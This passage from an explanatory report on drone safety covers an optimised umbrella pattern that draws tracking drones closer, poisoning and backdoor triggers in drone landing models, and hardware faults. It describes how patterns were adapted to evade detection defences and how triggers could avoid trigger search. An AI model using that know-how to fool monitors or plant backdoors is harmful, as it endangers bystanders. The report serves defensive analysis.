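2. In each new image, a learned model called a tracker searches for whatever best matches the template.
3. The tracker proposes several boxes, each with a position, a width, a height and a confidence score. The software keeps the one with the highest score.
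4. The distance control compares this box with the original. It turns, climbs or moves sideways to keep the box in the centre of the image, and flies forward if the box has shrunk or backward if it has grown.
5. The flight controller carries out the command and keeps the drone stable.

The fourth step relies on the geometry that also makes a distant cable thin: height in pixels is the focal length times the real height, divided by the distance d. Suppose a drone stays 6 metres away by keeping the box 200 pixels tall, so that the focal length times the person's height is 1,200. If the tracker now reports half the true height, the box measures 100 pixels, as it would for a person 12 metres away. The drone flies forward until the reported height is 200 pixels again:

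`0.5 × 1,200 / d = 200, so d = 3 metres`

At that point the person's true height in the image is 400 pixels. In general, the new distance equals the old distance times the fraction of the true height that the tracker reports.

The fraction has to refer to the box's height. Xie and colleagues define their shrink rate as a ratio of areas, but their proof uses lengths. A box with half the area and the same shape is still 71% as tall, so the drone would stop at 4.2 metres, not 3.

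A contextual fault can cause this kind of error without an attacker. For example, if a person 1.7 metres tall crouches to 0.9 metres, a drone that relies on box height alone to judge distance will move from 6 metres away to about 3.2.

### How a pattern misleads a tracker

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a learned model give a wrong answer. It can be an image with changes too slight for a person to notice, or a conspicuous pattern on a real object, like this umbrella. It does not change the model, unlike attacks that corrupt a model before flight.

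The pattern has to make the tracker place a small box on part of the umbrella with high confidence. If the confidence were low, the drone would probably stop following instead of coming closer.

With full access to the model, an attacker can calculate how a small change in each part of the pattern would affect the box, then make many such changes in the useful direction. A pattern adjusted for one image would probably fail in the next, when the drone had moved or the sun had gone in. The calculation therefore looks for the pattern with the lowest average error over many simulated conditions:

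`minimise over A: average over T of error(tracker output for T(A))`

Here A is the pattern and T is a random combination of viewing angle, rotation, brightness, contrast, colour and noise. The error is the difference between the tracker's output and the small, high-confidence box the attacker wants.

The pattern has to work at a range of distances, because the camera's view of it changes as the drone approaches. If the tracker always reports half the true height, the drone in the example stops at 3 metres. To bring the drone to half a metre, the reported height has to fall to one twelfth of the true height during the approach. Xie and colleagues simulated the approach and optimised the pattern for each stage. The resulting design contains progressively smaller details that a tracker can lock onto as the camera gets nearer.

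### Results on recorded video

Most of the study's numbers come from recorded video, with the pattern added by software. The drone could not react, so these tests measure the tracker's error, not how the drone would fly. A frame counted as a success if the tracker's box was small enough relative to the umbrella, lay entirely inside it and had a high enough confidence score. Xie and colleagues averaged the success rate over a range of limits for size and confidence. For comparison, they tested an umbrella showing a photograph of the tracked person.

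| Tracker | Photograph | Pattern without simulated approach | Pattern with simulated approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 46.3% | 42.0% | 78.7% |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet | 37.2% | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet | 24.9% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet | 35.5% | 32.1% | 49.1% |
| Average | 36.0% | 33.9% | 53.6% |

Without the simulated approach, the optimised pattern did slightly worse on average than the photograph. But the photograph's performance depended much more on the scene. When both the person and the place were new, its average fell to 12.6%, while the pattern with the simulated approach reached 34.0%.

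These scores are for an attacker who knows which tracker the drone uses. When Xie and colleagues tried each pattern on the trackers it was not designed for, patterns made with the simulated approach averaged 4.0% and those made without it averaged 13.1%. The designs that could pull a drone closest were therefore the least likely to work on a drone with an unfamiliar tracker. The highest score, 18.2%, came from a pattern for MixFormer that had come to resemble a standing person.

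The team also filmed printed umbrellas with a phone and later ran the trackers on the footage. The patterns worked at up to 20 metres, and some worked at 30 or 40. This is better evidence than adding the pattern by software because it includes real light and fabric, but this test didn't use a flying drone either.

### Results with real drones

The study has two sets of closed-loop results, in which the tracker's output affects where the drone goes next, and they deserve different weight.

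For the first set, the team built its own drone, and a person carried it towards the umbrella until the box had regained its original size, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. Both patterns designed with the simulated approach brought the drone within half a metre every time, and the four designed without it never did. This agrees with the geometry, but a carried drone doesn't have to deal with momentum, wind or vibration, and it cannot lose its target by swerving. The reported 100% success at getting within 9 metres is even weaker evidence, because some of the trials started inside that distance.

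The other set consists of real flights by three consumer drones whose software the team did not know. Each drone made ten flights:

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 8 of 10 |

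Xie and colleagues considered a drone 9 metres away close enough to catch with a net. A known projector attack on stereo cameras has a range of 6 metres, and a drone half a metre away is within a person's reach. In their demonstrations, they captured the Mini 4 Pro, and a person crashed the HoverAir by hitting it with the umbrella.

In the last column, *FlyTrap* counts any flight that ended within half a metre as a "crash". A Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *Dron sám vletí do člověka, stačí mu ukázat potištěný deštník*, states that the Neo fell after a collision in 60% of flights. The "crash" measure does not establish that, although the team did observe collisions.

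Only the MixFormer pattern resembling a person worked on these drones. In *FlyTrap*, the extended version of the study, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) also tested a plain black umbrella as a control, and none of the three drones reacted to it in ten repeated tests. The drones therefore probably did not come closer merely because an umbrella hid most of the person. Another pattern with similar brightness also failed, so the design itself seems to matter.

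Ten flights are too few to estimate these rates precisely. A result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, and the Mini 4 Pro's true rate could be as high as 26% even with no close approach in ten flights.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro checks its tracking more thoroughly than the two lighter drones. The starting distances are a simpler explanation. To bring a drone from 2 metres to half a metre, the tracking box must shrink to a quarter of its true height, but from 12 metres it must shrink to one twenty-fourth. The pattern that worked was also of the type that had failed to bring the carried drone that close. Obstacle sensing could also have stopped the Mini 4 Pro. Flying all three drones from the same starting distance would help separate these explanations.

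The team reported the weakness to DJI and HoverAir before publication. Neither the study nor the university's announcement (Bell, 2026, *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*) mentions a reply or fix from either company.

### Software that looks for inconsistencies

The study tested three published defences against patterns that the team had adapted to evade them. All three check for results inconsistent with a real person moving normally.

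PercepGuard checks whether the last ten bounding boxes have the shape and movement of a pedestrian. It raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases with the ordinary pattern, but in 2.8% when the pattern produced boxes with human proportions. It also raised an alarm in 0.7% of cases without an attack.

VOGUES compares the tracker with a separate object detector and a model that estimates body posture. The adapted pattern reduced its alarm rate from 88.8% to 52.4%. An ordinary umbrella set off the alarm 66.3% of the time. On a wet day in a city, an operator would have to tolerate alarms for most people carrying umbrellas, or allow for umbrellas and miss many attacks.

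VisionGuard looks for sudden changes in the drone's movement. In a simulator, it did not detect the attack at any setting, even at settings where normal following triggered an alarm. The test used one attack sequence of about 13 seconds, so it shows that a smooth approach can evade the method but gives little evidence of how often.

On recorded video, the adapted patterns lost little of their effect. The flights with commercial drones did not include them, and making them requires knowledge of both the defence and the tracker. The results are a good reason not to rely on these checks alone, but weaker evidence that an attacker could defeat them outdoors on an unknown drone.

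One general defense is adversarial training, in which a model learns from misleading examples, but Xie and colleagues found no version made for trackers of this kind. Another cleans up the image during flight, but it is too slow for a drone that has to keep its target in view.

### Police, filming and delivery drones

Filming drones are closest to the ones in the study. Some follow at 2 metres by default, which leaves little room for a mistake.

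DroneXL (2026) extends the warning to border patrols, police aircraft and security drones, none of which the study tested. Bell quotes Xie as saying that operating such drones in public or in police work "should be reconsidered". The concern is reasonable for any drone that controls its distance by box size, but the danger depends on how far away the drone flies. If the tracker reports a box half its true height, a drone at 100 metres closes to 50, still well out of reach. To bring the same drone within 9 metres, the box would have to shrink to 9% of its true height. The extended study notes that one police drone can read a licence plate from about 250 metres with its zoom camera. Such a drone might also respond to a small box by zooming in instead of flying closer.

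The consumer results are more relevant to a police or security drone that follows at 10 metres. In one recorded flight, the Mini 4 Pro was 5.3 metres up, descending at 2.5 metres a second and moving forward at 5. If it had continued, it would have reached head height in about a second and a half. In a crowd, the drone could hit someone standing between it and the umbrella, even if the attacker only wanted to catch the drone.

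Other people nearby do not necessarily draw the tracker away. Xie and colleagues added the pattern to a video in which someone walked close past the umbrella, and the tracker stayed on it. Trackers of this kind search only the area around the last box, and that area shrinks with the box, so the real person may soon be outside it. The video had only one passer-by, however, and a dense crowd would often hide part of the umbrella, which might make the tracker lose it or switch to somebody else.

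Bystanders may not notice anything wrong. In a survey of 200 people, 158 did not consider an umbrella on a dry day abnormal. But they watched a video of someone simply holding an umbrella in a crowd, and aiming one steadily at a drone would look stranger. The drone's pilot has better evidence, because the controller's screen shows the tracking box shrinking onto the umbrella. A pilot who sees this and takes over while the drone is still far enough away should be able to defeat the attack.

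People can have legitimate reasons to stop a drone. *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own* (Magill, 2026) quotes Alfred Chen, one of the team's leaders, calling the discovery a "double-edged sword", since it could help people being stalked with a drone. But drawing a drone closer is a risky form of self-defence, given the collisions in the tests.

This attack doesn't work on a delivery drone flying a planned route, because the drone isn't following a person or trying to keep a bounding box the same size. A pattern on the ground might still make its obstacle detector miss a person or detect one who isn't there. These errors would probably lead to an unsafe descent or an abandoned delivery, but the study tested neither.

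### A minimum distance the tracker cannot override

The most direct protection is to measure the distance with something other than the tracker. Centrum.cz also suggests a sensor that works independently of the camera. Lidar, radar or ultrasound could measure the distance to the nearest surface ahead, whether umbrella or person, and the flight software would block any command that brought the drone too close to it.

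The limit has to allow for braking. At 5 metres a second forward and 2.5 down, the Mini 4 Pro's total speed was about 5.6 metres a second. Assuming, as before, a half-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, it would need 5.9 metres to stop. To stay 3 metres from people, it would have to start braking almost 9 metres away. If the software limited the approach to 1 metre a second, the drone could stop in 0.6 metres. It would take longer to catch up with a runner, but it could still follow at full speed while the measured distance remained large.

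The same sensor could check the tracker. In the first example, box height multiplied by distance should stay near 1,200. A box 100 pixels tall at a measured 6 metres gives 600, so either the person has crouched or the tracker is wrong. In either case the drone should stay where it is.

Some of this is possible without new hardware. If the drone is 4 metres above its target, the camera points about 42 degrees below the horizon when the target is 6 metres away in a straight line, and about 19 degrees when it is 12 metres away. A false box changes the target's apparent size but not this angle, so the software can detect the contradiction on level ground. Setting a minimum flying height while following people would be simpler, and would keep the drone out of reach even if every distance estimate were wrong.

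A second camera would be a less independent backup. Stereo vision measures distance, but the projector attack targets those measurements at a range of up to 6 metres. A pattern that drew the drone inside this range could expose the backup to that attack. The team's drone carried a depth camera, but its controller steered by the size of the box, so the study did not test whether a measured minimum distance would have stopped the approach. This would be easy to test with the same umbrella and drone, with the limit switched on and off.

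## Models corrupted before the drone takes off

The umbrella attack shows a misleading image to a model that works properly. An attacker with access to the training data can instead corrupt the model itself, months before any drone uses it.

Suppose a developer trains a landing model on images labeled "usable" or "unusable". Poisoning means corrupting some of those examples. If an attacker swaps the labels on thousands of them, the model makes more mistakes everywhere. To create a backdoor, the attacker instead adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some images of unusable ground and labels them "usable". The model still judges ordinary ground correctly but learns to accept any ground with the mark. Some sources, including an August 2026 project report from ITEA, a European research programme, count backdoors as a kind of poisoning.

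General poisoning is easier to notice than a backdoor because it lowers accuracy. According to *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), which covers road vehicles, a model poisoned this way is therefore unlikely to reach production, but defence against backdoors is an open problem.

### Where corruption can enter

If drones collect training images outdoors, an attacker may be able to corrupt the model without access to the developer's computers, by placing marked objects where the drones will film. Checking the labels may not help, because in a "clean-label" attack every label is correct. *Follow My Eyes* (2026), a study of models that predict where people look, describes such attacks and notes that early backdoors in image classifiers needed only a small number of poisoned samples. A purchased dataset carries the same risk, and the buyer knows less about how the seller collected it.

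Attackers can also plant a backdoor in a pretrained model that developers later build on. Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, built their landing model on VGG16, a network already trained on general photographs. They trained the layers they had added, then adjusted the last four layers of VGG16 and left its earlier layers unchanged. Nothing suggests that VGG16 is corrupt, but if those earlier layers had contained a backdoor, it could have survived in the landing model.

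In federated learning, a fleet trains one model together. Each drone learns from its own images and sends a server the resulting changes to the model:

`new model = old model + average of the drones' changes`

With 100 drones, one poisoned drone has 1% of the influence if the server limits the size of each drone's change to the model. Without a limit, one very large change can outweigh the other 99. The server never receives the images, so its operators can't inspect them.

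Some experimental drones keep learning in flight. *FIRA*, a study by Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, simulated a drone that labeled new images of its landing pad by itself. When an attacker put a mark near the pad, the drone's model learned to treat the mark as a sign of a valid pad. If the drone keeps that model, it starts its next flight with this backdoor in place.

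The last way to corrupt a model before takeoff is through a software update. An attacker who replaces the model file before the developer sends it out corrupts the model on every drone that installs the update.

### Poisoned images of litter

In *AI Robustness against Attacks in City-Scale Autonomous Drone Deployments*, Ottun, Akintola and colleagues (2024) poisoned image data and used explanation methods to look for the damage. Ottun's doctoral thesis, *Practical Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence with Human Oversight* (2025), describes the experiments in more detail. The team chose litter recognition as a harmless substitute for navigation.

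In the first experiment, a drone's thermal camera measured how long three objects took to lose the sun's warmth, which helps to identify their material. The times were 62.5 seconds for a plastic bottle, 72.5 for a cardboard cup and 82 for a face mask. After the team blurred 10% of the data, the times fell to 51.5, 51.1 and 38.4 seconds. The bottle and cup became almost indistinguishable, and the mask went from slowest to fastest. Steganography, which hides extra data in an image, did not change the times. This experiment altered the input data, so it provides little evidence about a model trained on bad examples.

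The second experiment did involve training. The team used 2,276 photographs of six kinds of litter to train an image classifier and kept 251 for testing. They poisoned between 10% and 40% of the data:

| Share poisoned | Accuracy with blurring | Accuracy with steganography |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 61% | 52% |
| 20% | 53% | 52% |
| 30% | 53% | 62% |
| 40% | 60% | 67% |

Poisoning a larger share of the images did not always lower accuracy further. Ottun suggests that a small share of poisoned images confuses the model, while a larger share makes the poisoned patterns dominate. Chance may also have contributed. With only 251 test images, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way, so the 3-point loss when 40% of the images were poisoned using steganography could be noise. Ottun writes that steganography did more damage than blurring, but this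 was true only when 10% or 20% of the images were poisoned.

Steganography lowered the photograph classifier's performance by up to 18 points but had no effect on the thermal times, which is a reason to doubt Ottun's claim that his findings apply to any system that uses computer vision. Developers also often blur training images to make a model more robust, so the loss from blurring may depend on details of this classifier. The experiments show that bad data can seriously damage a model, but not how much accuracy a drone's obstacle detector would lose.

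### What an explanation method computes

An explanation method estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a model's answer. The simplest of the three that Ottun and colleagues used, occlusion sensitivity, covers one patch at a time and runs the model again:

`importance of a patch = score(whole image) − score(image with the patch covered)`

Suppose a landing model gives some rough ground a "usable" score of 0.95, and the score falls to 0.05 when the software covers a small chessboard pattern in the corner. The pattern's importance is the drop in score, 0.90. A reviewer would see at once that the model was scoring the pattern instead of the ground.

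SHAP, the second method, also accounts for how one patch's effect depends on which others are visible. Suppose the score is 0.9 with patches A and B visible, 0.8 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.1 with neither. Adding A raises the score by 0.7 if B is hidden and by 0.6 if B is visible, so A's importance is the average, 0.65. B's importance, calculated the same way, is 0.15. The two add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The third method, LIME, hides many random combinations of patches, fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores and uses each patch's weight as its importance.

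Ottun assessed the methods by how much the values for the poisoned pixels varied, measured as their standard deviation divided by their mean. For blurring, this ratio averaged 0.35 with LIME, 0.30 with occlusion and 0.17 with SHAP. For steganography, the averages were 0.22, 0.26 and 0.10. Ottun interprets a higher ratio as better identification of poisoned data, which would make SHAP the weakest method.

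These numbers do not measure how many poisoned images would set off an alarm or how many clean ones would do so by mistake. An operator needs both figures, but the thesis does not report them. The thesis also states that the values were higher for steganography than for blurring, but the printed averages show the opposite, so its suggestion that the methods can indicate the type of attack is unreliable.

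Explanation methods are better suited to backdoors, because a trigger can stand out as one suspicious patch. But the reviewer must already have an image that contains the trigger. Checking every image in flight would avoid this problem, but it would take a lot of computation. With a grid of 100 patches and ten images a second, occlusion would need 1,000 extra runs of the model every second. Ottun also warns that these methods require prior knowledge of the likely attacks and drain the drone's resources.

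### A chessboard on the landing pad

Ahmari and colleagues studied a backdoor, which they call a Trojan. They filmed several landing pads from a custom-built aircraft and extracted more than 5,000 images, with varied light, angles and obstacles meant to represent a city. They used 60% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They added a small chessboard pattern to 30% of the training images and labeled those images incorrectly. They chose the smallest of three pattern sizes, 5 by 5, because it caused errors while being hard to notice.

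Ahmari and colleagues report testing DroNet, a navigation network that predicts a steering angle and a probability of collision (Marcello, 2025, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*). But the network they describe is an image classifier based on VGG16. Its 15,241,025 parameters are exactly the number for VGG16's image layers plus one layer of 1,024 units and a single output, so it probably answers one yes-or-no question about each image and does not steer.

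Accuracy was 96.4% on clean images and 73.3% on images described as triggered. If every image in the second group contained the chessboard, the trigger spoiled about a quarter of the answers that would otherwise have been right. That would be a weak backdoor for a model trained on so many poisoned examples. But if only 30% of the group contained it, as in the training data, the model must have been wrong on about 81% of those images. The study does not report the success rate of the trigger itself, which would show which case is true.

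The clean accuracy may also be too high. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a random split puts almost the same picture in both the training and test sets. Ahmari and colleagues don't say whether they kept all the images of each video or landing pad in the same set. They also announce a framework for identifying infected models but report no detection or false-alarm rate for it.

### Would the drone have landed badly?

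No drone landed using this model, so the fall in accuracy doesn't measure how often landings would be unsafe. The danger depends mostly on which kind of error the model makes. In the study's example, the model classifies a safe landing zone as unsafe. The drone would then probably abort and look for another spot, which is dangerous mainly if its battery is low. Classifying an occupied or uneven pad as safe would endanger people more directly.

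A drone also sees the pad in hundreds of images as it descends. A mark painted on the pad would be in every image, so the model's errors would be correlated. It might be wrong about one pad for the whole descent and right about the next. A majority vote across the images might not correct such errors, although it would almost never fail if the model had an independent 26.7% chance of being wrong on each image.

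However, a painted mark looks larger to the camera as the drone comes down. If "5 by 5" means pixels in the model's 224-pixel-wide image, the trigger covers about 2% of the width of every picture. For a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a painted mark would have to be about 1.1 metres wide to cover that much from a height of 43 metres, but only 10 centimetres wide from 4 metres. Because a painted mark has a fixed size, it might work during only part of the descent.

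Other sensors could still prevent the landing. A lidar that measures whether the ground is flat and empty has no learned trigger. If the software lands the drone only when the lidar measures flat, empty ground and the classifier labels the spot safe, a backdoor in the classifier can block a landing but can't cause one by itself.

Huang and colleagues come closer to showing a physical effect. In 12 of their 48 simulated crashes, automatic landing failed on a drone that had learned a backdoor. This supports the claim that a corrupted landing model can make a drone crash, but it doesn't show how often that would happen, because the study started from crashes and did not count safe landings.

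### Why ordinary tests miss it

A backdoored model can score as well as a clean one on a test set that doesn't contain the trigger. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a drone learned a backdoor while following a vehicle and then crashed. Its model, as reconstructed on the ground after the crash, scored 98.59% on the pre-flight test images, the same as before the flight.

Even a few triggered images would hardly show. If t is the share of test images with the trigger, then:

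`measured accuracy = (1 − t) × clean accuracy + t × triggered accuracy`

Based on the landing study's figures, measured accuracy falls from 96.4% to about 96.2% when 1 image in 100 contains a trigger. In a test of 1,000 images, chance alone would move the result by up to about 1.2 points.

Additional ordinary test flights have the same weakness, since nobody would have put the trigger mark on the test range. Guessing the mark is also impractical. A grid of 5 by 5 squares has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible black-and-white patterns, before allowing for colour, size and position.

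Once a model passes its tests, a developer usually installs the same copy on many aircraft. This creates a risk of common-cause failure, like the one that brought down two drones at Pendleton after one software update. If the trigger works on one drone, it should work on every other drone with that model in similar conditions. An attacker could mark 50 landing sites with the trigger and affect drones at all of them without touching an aircraft. A spare computer running the same model would produce the same error. A second model from another developer is a better backup, unless both developers started from the same pretrained network.

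### Defences against an attacker who knows them

Data provenance is a record of where each image came from and who labeled it, with a digital fingerprint that exposes later changes. If a supplier is found to be dishonest, the developer can remove its images and retrain the model. An attacker can instead leave the files alone and put a marked object in the street, so that the images are genuine and the record shows nothing unusual.

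A digital signature lets a drone confirm that its model file is the one the developer released. The drone can then reject a file that was swapped on its way to the fleet, unless the attacker has the signing key. But if a backdoor entered during training, the developer signs it along with the rest of the model. Signing the pretrained network and the datasets as well would help trace where the backdoor came from, though a signature can't show that any of them is harmless.

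Trigger search looks for the backdoor directly. The software calculates the smallest change that makes the model give the same answer for many different images:

`minimise size(A), subject to: model(x + A) = "usable" for most images x of unusable ground`

Here A is the added pattern. Making a clean model accept a car park, a pond and a hedge should take a large change, so if a few pixels are enough, the model is suspect. This test works best on a fixed, compact mark such as the chessboard, so an informed attacker would choose something else. *Follow My Eyes* describes invisible triggers and others that vary with the image. Triggers don't have to be visual. In *StepTrigger* (2026), a study of legged robots, the trigger is the robot's state of contact. For a drone, an equivalent might be a certain height or speed, which a search through images would not find.

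The search can also give confusing results when it does find something. Huang and colleagues applied an existing detection method to the reconstructed models. In one landing case, the backdoor changed category 9 into category 6. The method flagged categories 2 and 4 when it had the least data from the drone, and six categories, including the right one, when it had more. An investigator would know that something was wrong with the model but not what the attacker had intended.

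Explanation checks have a similar weakness. They expose triggers that are small and far from the landing surface, so an attacker could evade them by spreading a faint pattern across the whole image or hiding it in the pad's normal markings. If the pattern were in the markings, the method would highlight the pad, as it should for a healthy model. Ottun and colleagues did not test poison designed to evade their checks. In the umbrella experiments, an adapted pattern evaded one defence almost completely, which is a reason for caution.

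Ottun also proposes AntiVenom, which monitors the processor's speed, memory use and temperature while a drone trains its copy of a shared model. These measurements can reveal changes in workload caused by poisoned data, without access to the model. AntiVenom can't help if the model was already corrupt when the developer bought it, and an attacker who knew about the method could try to keep the workload normal.

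Provenance records and signatures are worth having despite these gaps, because they take little effort and make several attacks harder. Independent sensing protects the drone better in flight, since it doesn't depend on finding the trigger beforehand.

### Has it happened?

None of these studies reports a confirmed poisoning of a civil drone fleet, and *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* found no reports of poisoning incidents involving road vehicles in the press or in research up to 2024. Attackers have easier options, such as jamming, that don't require access to a training process.

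The lack of cases is only moderately reassuring, because a backdoor that nobody has triggered causes no accident to investigate, and one that has caused a crash could look like an ordinary perception error. Huang and colleagues' method, which sends parts of the model and flight data to the ground during the flight, correctly attributed 46 of the 48 crashes to the model. But the model was at fault in all 48, so the result doesn't show how often the method would wrongly attribute a crash to the model when the cause was wind or a broken motor.

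## Faults inside the drone: processors, sensors and power

In 2019, two Matternet M2 drones from Swiss Post's delivery service for laboratory samples crashed in Zurich within four months. Both had internal faults, and each switched off its motors and released a parachute. The first drone's parachute worked over a lake in January. In May, the second drone's parachute line snapped, and the drone fell into a wood about 50 metres from a group of small children.

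The service had made about 3,000 successful flights before the January accident, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Swiss Post Suspends Drone Delivery Service After Second Crash*. The M2 has four propellers and weighs up to 13.2 kilograms. A flight director monitors it and can order it to land, hover, continue or return, but cannot steer it by hand once it is out of sight.

### Two parachutes over Zurich

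On 25 January, an M2 drone carrying blood samples was crossing Lake Zurich at about 19 metres a second when its satellite receiver and landing sensor lost power, although the main battery was still working. The most likely cause was a short circuit between closely spaced pins in a connector, according to the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's 2019 report, *Summarischer Bericht*. After five seconds without a position, the software stopped the motors and released the parachute at a height of 60 metres. The drone hit the water at about 4 metres a second and sank. Nobody was hurt, and the samples were undamaged.

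Matternet then replaced the connector and gave every drone two receivers with redundant power. In test flights, the company cut the power to one receiver and confirmed that the drone could keep flying. The second receiver protects against a wet or faulty connector, but jamming would block both. If Matternet kept the five-second rule, a jammer could still make the drone stop its motors over a street.

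The drone that crashed on 9 May was flying back empty from the University of Zurich. Its three inertial units began to register strong vibrations less than a minute after takeoff. STSB's *Final Report No. 2390* (2023) shows that two of the units continued to agree while the third diverged. The software could use only two units, and Matternet had selected the diverging one and one of the other two. Without a third reading for comparison, the software had no way to determine which was wrong. After 22 seconds the disagreement passed a limit, and the drone stopped its motors.

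The parachute came out, but its line ran over a sharp edge on the frame and snapped. The drone fell about 100 metres. In the log, only two seconds separate the shutdown from the impact, but a free fall from that height takes about four and a half, so one of these figures must be wrong. The children and their two teachers did not hear the drone's alarm.

The STSB never established what caused the vibrations, but it considered a bird strike or an already damaged propeller most likely. The autopilot's default setting would have used the two units that agreed. Matternet had a good reason to change it, because the unit it left out had disagreed with the other two in test flights that January, but any fixed choice of two can turn out badly. A week before the crash, the flight controller's manufacturer had recommended using all three units, but only for a batch that did not include this controller.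 Matternet's software was also too old to use all three.

Matternet later selected the two units with vibration damping and kept the third as a backup. That makes a repeat less likely, although a majority vote still can't resolve a disagreement between two estimates. The company also removed the sharp edges, added a second parachute line and fitted a louder siren. In a reply published by the STSB, the Swiss aviation office admitted that both it and Matternet had overlooked the problem with the line during the design review.

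### What a flipped bit does

Some device-level faults leave no broken part to find. A processor stores numbers as rows of bits, each 0 or 1, and radiation or a low supply voltage can flip one. *PHOENIX* (2026), a study of how to protect the training of large language models, distinguishes three outcomes: no effect, a wrong result that nobody notices, and a crash. On a drone, the effect depends on where the bit is:

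- If the software overwrites the number before using it, the error vanishes.
- If the bit belongs to an intermediate result in the analysis of one camera image, it may spoil the answer for that image. The next image starts afresh.
- If the bit belongs to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, the error can affect every image until the computer reloads the model.

The position of the flipped bit also matters. In an eight-bit number the bits are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so a height of 100 metres is 01100100. Flipping the last bit gives 101 metres, which is harmless, but flipping the first gives 228 metres, and a drone that acted on this value would descend steeply.

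Navigation software often uses floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Suppose the next waypoint is 100 metres to the east. Flipping the sign bit puts it 100 metres to the west, and flipping one of the low exponent bits can put it at 50 or 400 metres. In a 64-bit number, flipping the last bit of the fraction moves the waypoint by less than the width of an atom.

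Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to find and correct flipped bits. *CREATE* (2026), a study of robots with learned planners and controllers, describes this as effective but finds faults in calculations harder to handle. Memory only has to return what the software stored, but checking a calculation may require repeating it.

### Flipping bits in flight

In *MAVFI*, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021) measured how much harm such errors do by deliberately causing them in simulated flights, a method called fault injection. A computer ran the whole navigation chain, from depth-camera images to a map, a route and flight commands. In each faulty flight, the team flipped one bit in one instruction. They assumed that error correction protected the memory.

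Researchers compared two protections. The first, a range check, learns how much each value normally changes from one moment to the next and raises an alarm at an unusual jump. The second, an autoencoder, is a small neural network that compresses all the monitored values into three numbers and tries to rebuild them. If the rebuilt values differ too much from the originals, the combination is suspicious even if each value looks normal alone. After an alarm, the software repeats part of the calculation.

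The table gives the share of flights that succeeded, based on 100 flights without faults and 300 in each of the other rows, for each environment:

| Condition | Factory | Farm | Sparse obstacles | Dense obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Fault, no protection | 91.7% | 97.3% | 88.3% | 75.3% |
| Fault, range check | 98.7% | 99.3% | 94.3% | 83.0% |
| Fault, autoencoder | 99.3% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 84.7% |

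A single flipped bit therefore lowered the success rate by up to about 10 percentage points. Some successful flights took much longer, by 93% in the worst case. The protected drones did almost as well as those without faults, but with only 100 fault-free flights, chance alone could move the 85% figure by about 7 points either way. Hsiao and colleagues caused the faults deliberately, so the table doesn't show how often real drones fail this way.

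Both protections added little computing time. The range check added up to 2.2%, mainly because the software sometimes had to rebuild the map (289 milliseconds) or the route (83 milliseconds). The autoencoder added at most 0.0062%. After an autoencoder alarm, the software repeated only the control calculation, which took 0.46 milliseconds.

Errors in perception usually did less harm than errors in planning and control. If one cell of the map wrongly shows free space, the cells around it still show the obstacle, but a wrong waypoint or speed can affect the flight directly. *VAP* (2024) therefore proposes software checks for perception, which needs a lot of computing but tolerates errors, and hardware protection for planning and control, which need little computing but are vulnerable. This division is sensible because duplicating a small calculation adds little overhead.

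Later work gives reasons not to rely too heavily on single-bit tests. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in a data-centre graphics processor and found that fewer than 40% of bit-flip events involved just one bit. Only about 1% of the undetected wrong results were infinite or not valid numbers, so a check for such values would have missed nearly all of them. These were permanent faults in a much larger chip, so a drone's processor may behave differently. According to *CREATE*, protections designed for rule-based robots may not transfer well to robots with learned planners and controllers.

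Developers can include bit errors when they train a drone's learned steering model. In *BERRY* (2023), a simulated drone's success rate fell below 85% when more than 0.01% of bits were wrong, which would be 800 bits in a model with a million eight-bit weights. Training with random bit flips kept the drop in success rate below 1%, even at a reduced chip voltage that cut processing energy by a factor of 3.4 and flight energy by about 16%. Over a crowded street, though, it would be safer to keep the normal voltage and treat the extra error tolerance as a reserve.

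### Correct answers that arrive too late

A slow processor can also endanger a drone. When a processor overheats, it typically lowers its clock speed to cool down, so every calculation takes longer. If this adds 0.2 seconds of delay, a drone flying at 15 metres a second travels 3 metres further on old information. With the half-second delay and the braking assumed earlier for the MK30, a drone at this speed needs 30 metres to stop, and the extra delay raises this to 33 metres.

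Overload can be worse than slow processing if images wait in a queue. Suppose that a camera takes ten images a second and the processor can analyse only eight. After ten seconds, 20 images are waiting, and the newest will wait two and a half seconds, during which the drone flies 37.5 metres. Software can avoid this by discarding old images and always analysing the newest. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) describes how drones that share video analysis can also become unresponsive or restart in mid-mission when they have too much work at once.

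A drone with a slow processor has to fly more slowly to remain safe. If it can detect an obstacle 30 metres away and reacts in half a second, it can fly at up to 15 metres a second, but if it takes 1.5 seconds to react, the limit is about 11 metres a second. In a simulation by Hsiao and colleagues, the same flight took 115 seconds with a powerful desktop processor and 322 seconds with a small one suited to drones. The small processor used less than a tenth of the power, but the flight used nearly three times as much energy because the drone stayed in the air longer.

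The drone's software can measure delays in image processing by comparing each image's timestamp with the current time. If the delay is growing, the software can slow the drone before it reaches an obstacle. A temperature sensor gives an earlier warning, since a processor usually heats up before it slows down.

### Less than a second for a gyroscope

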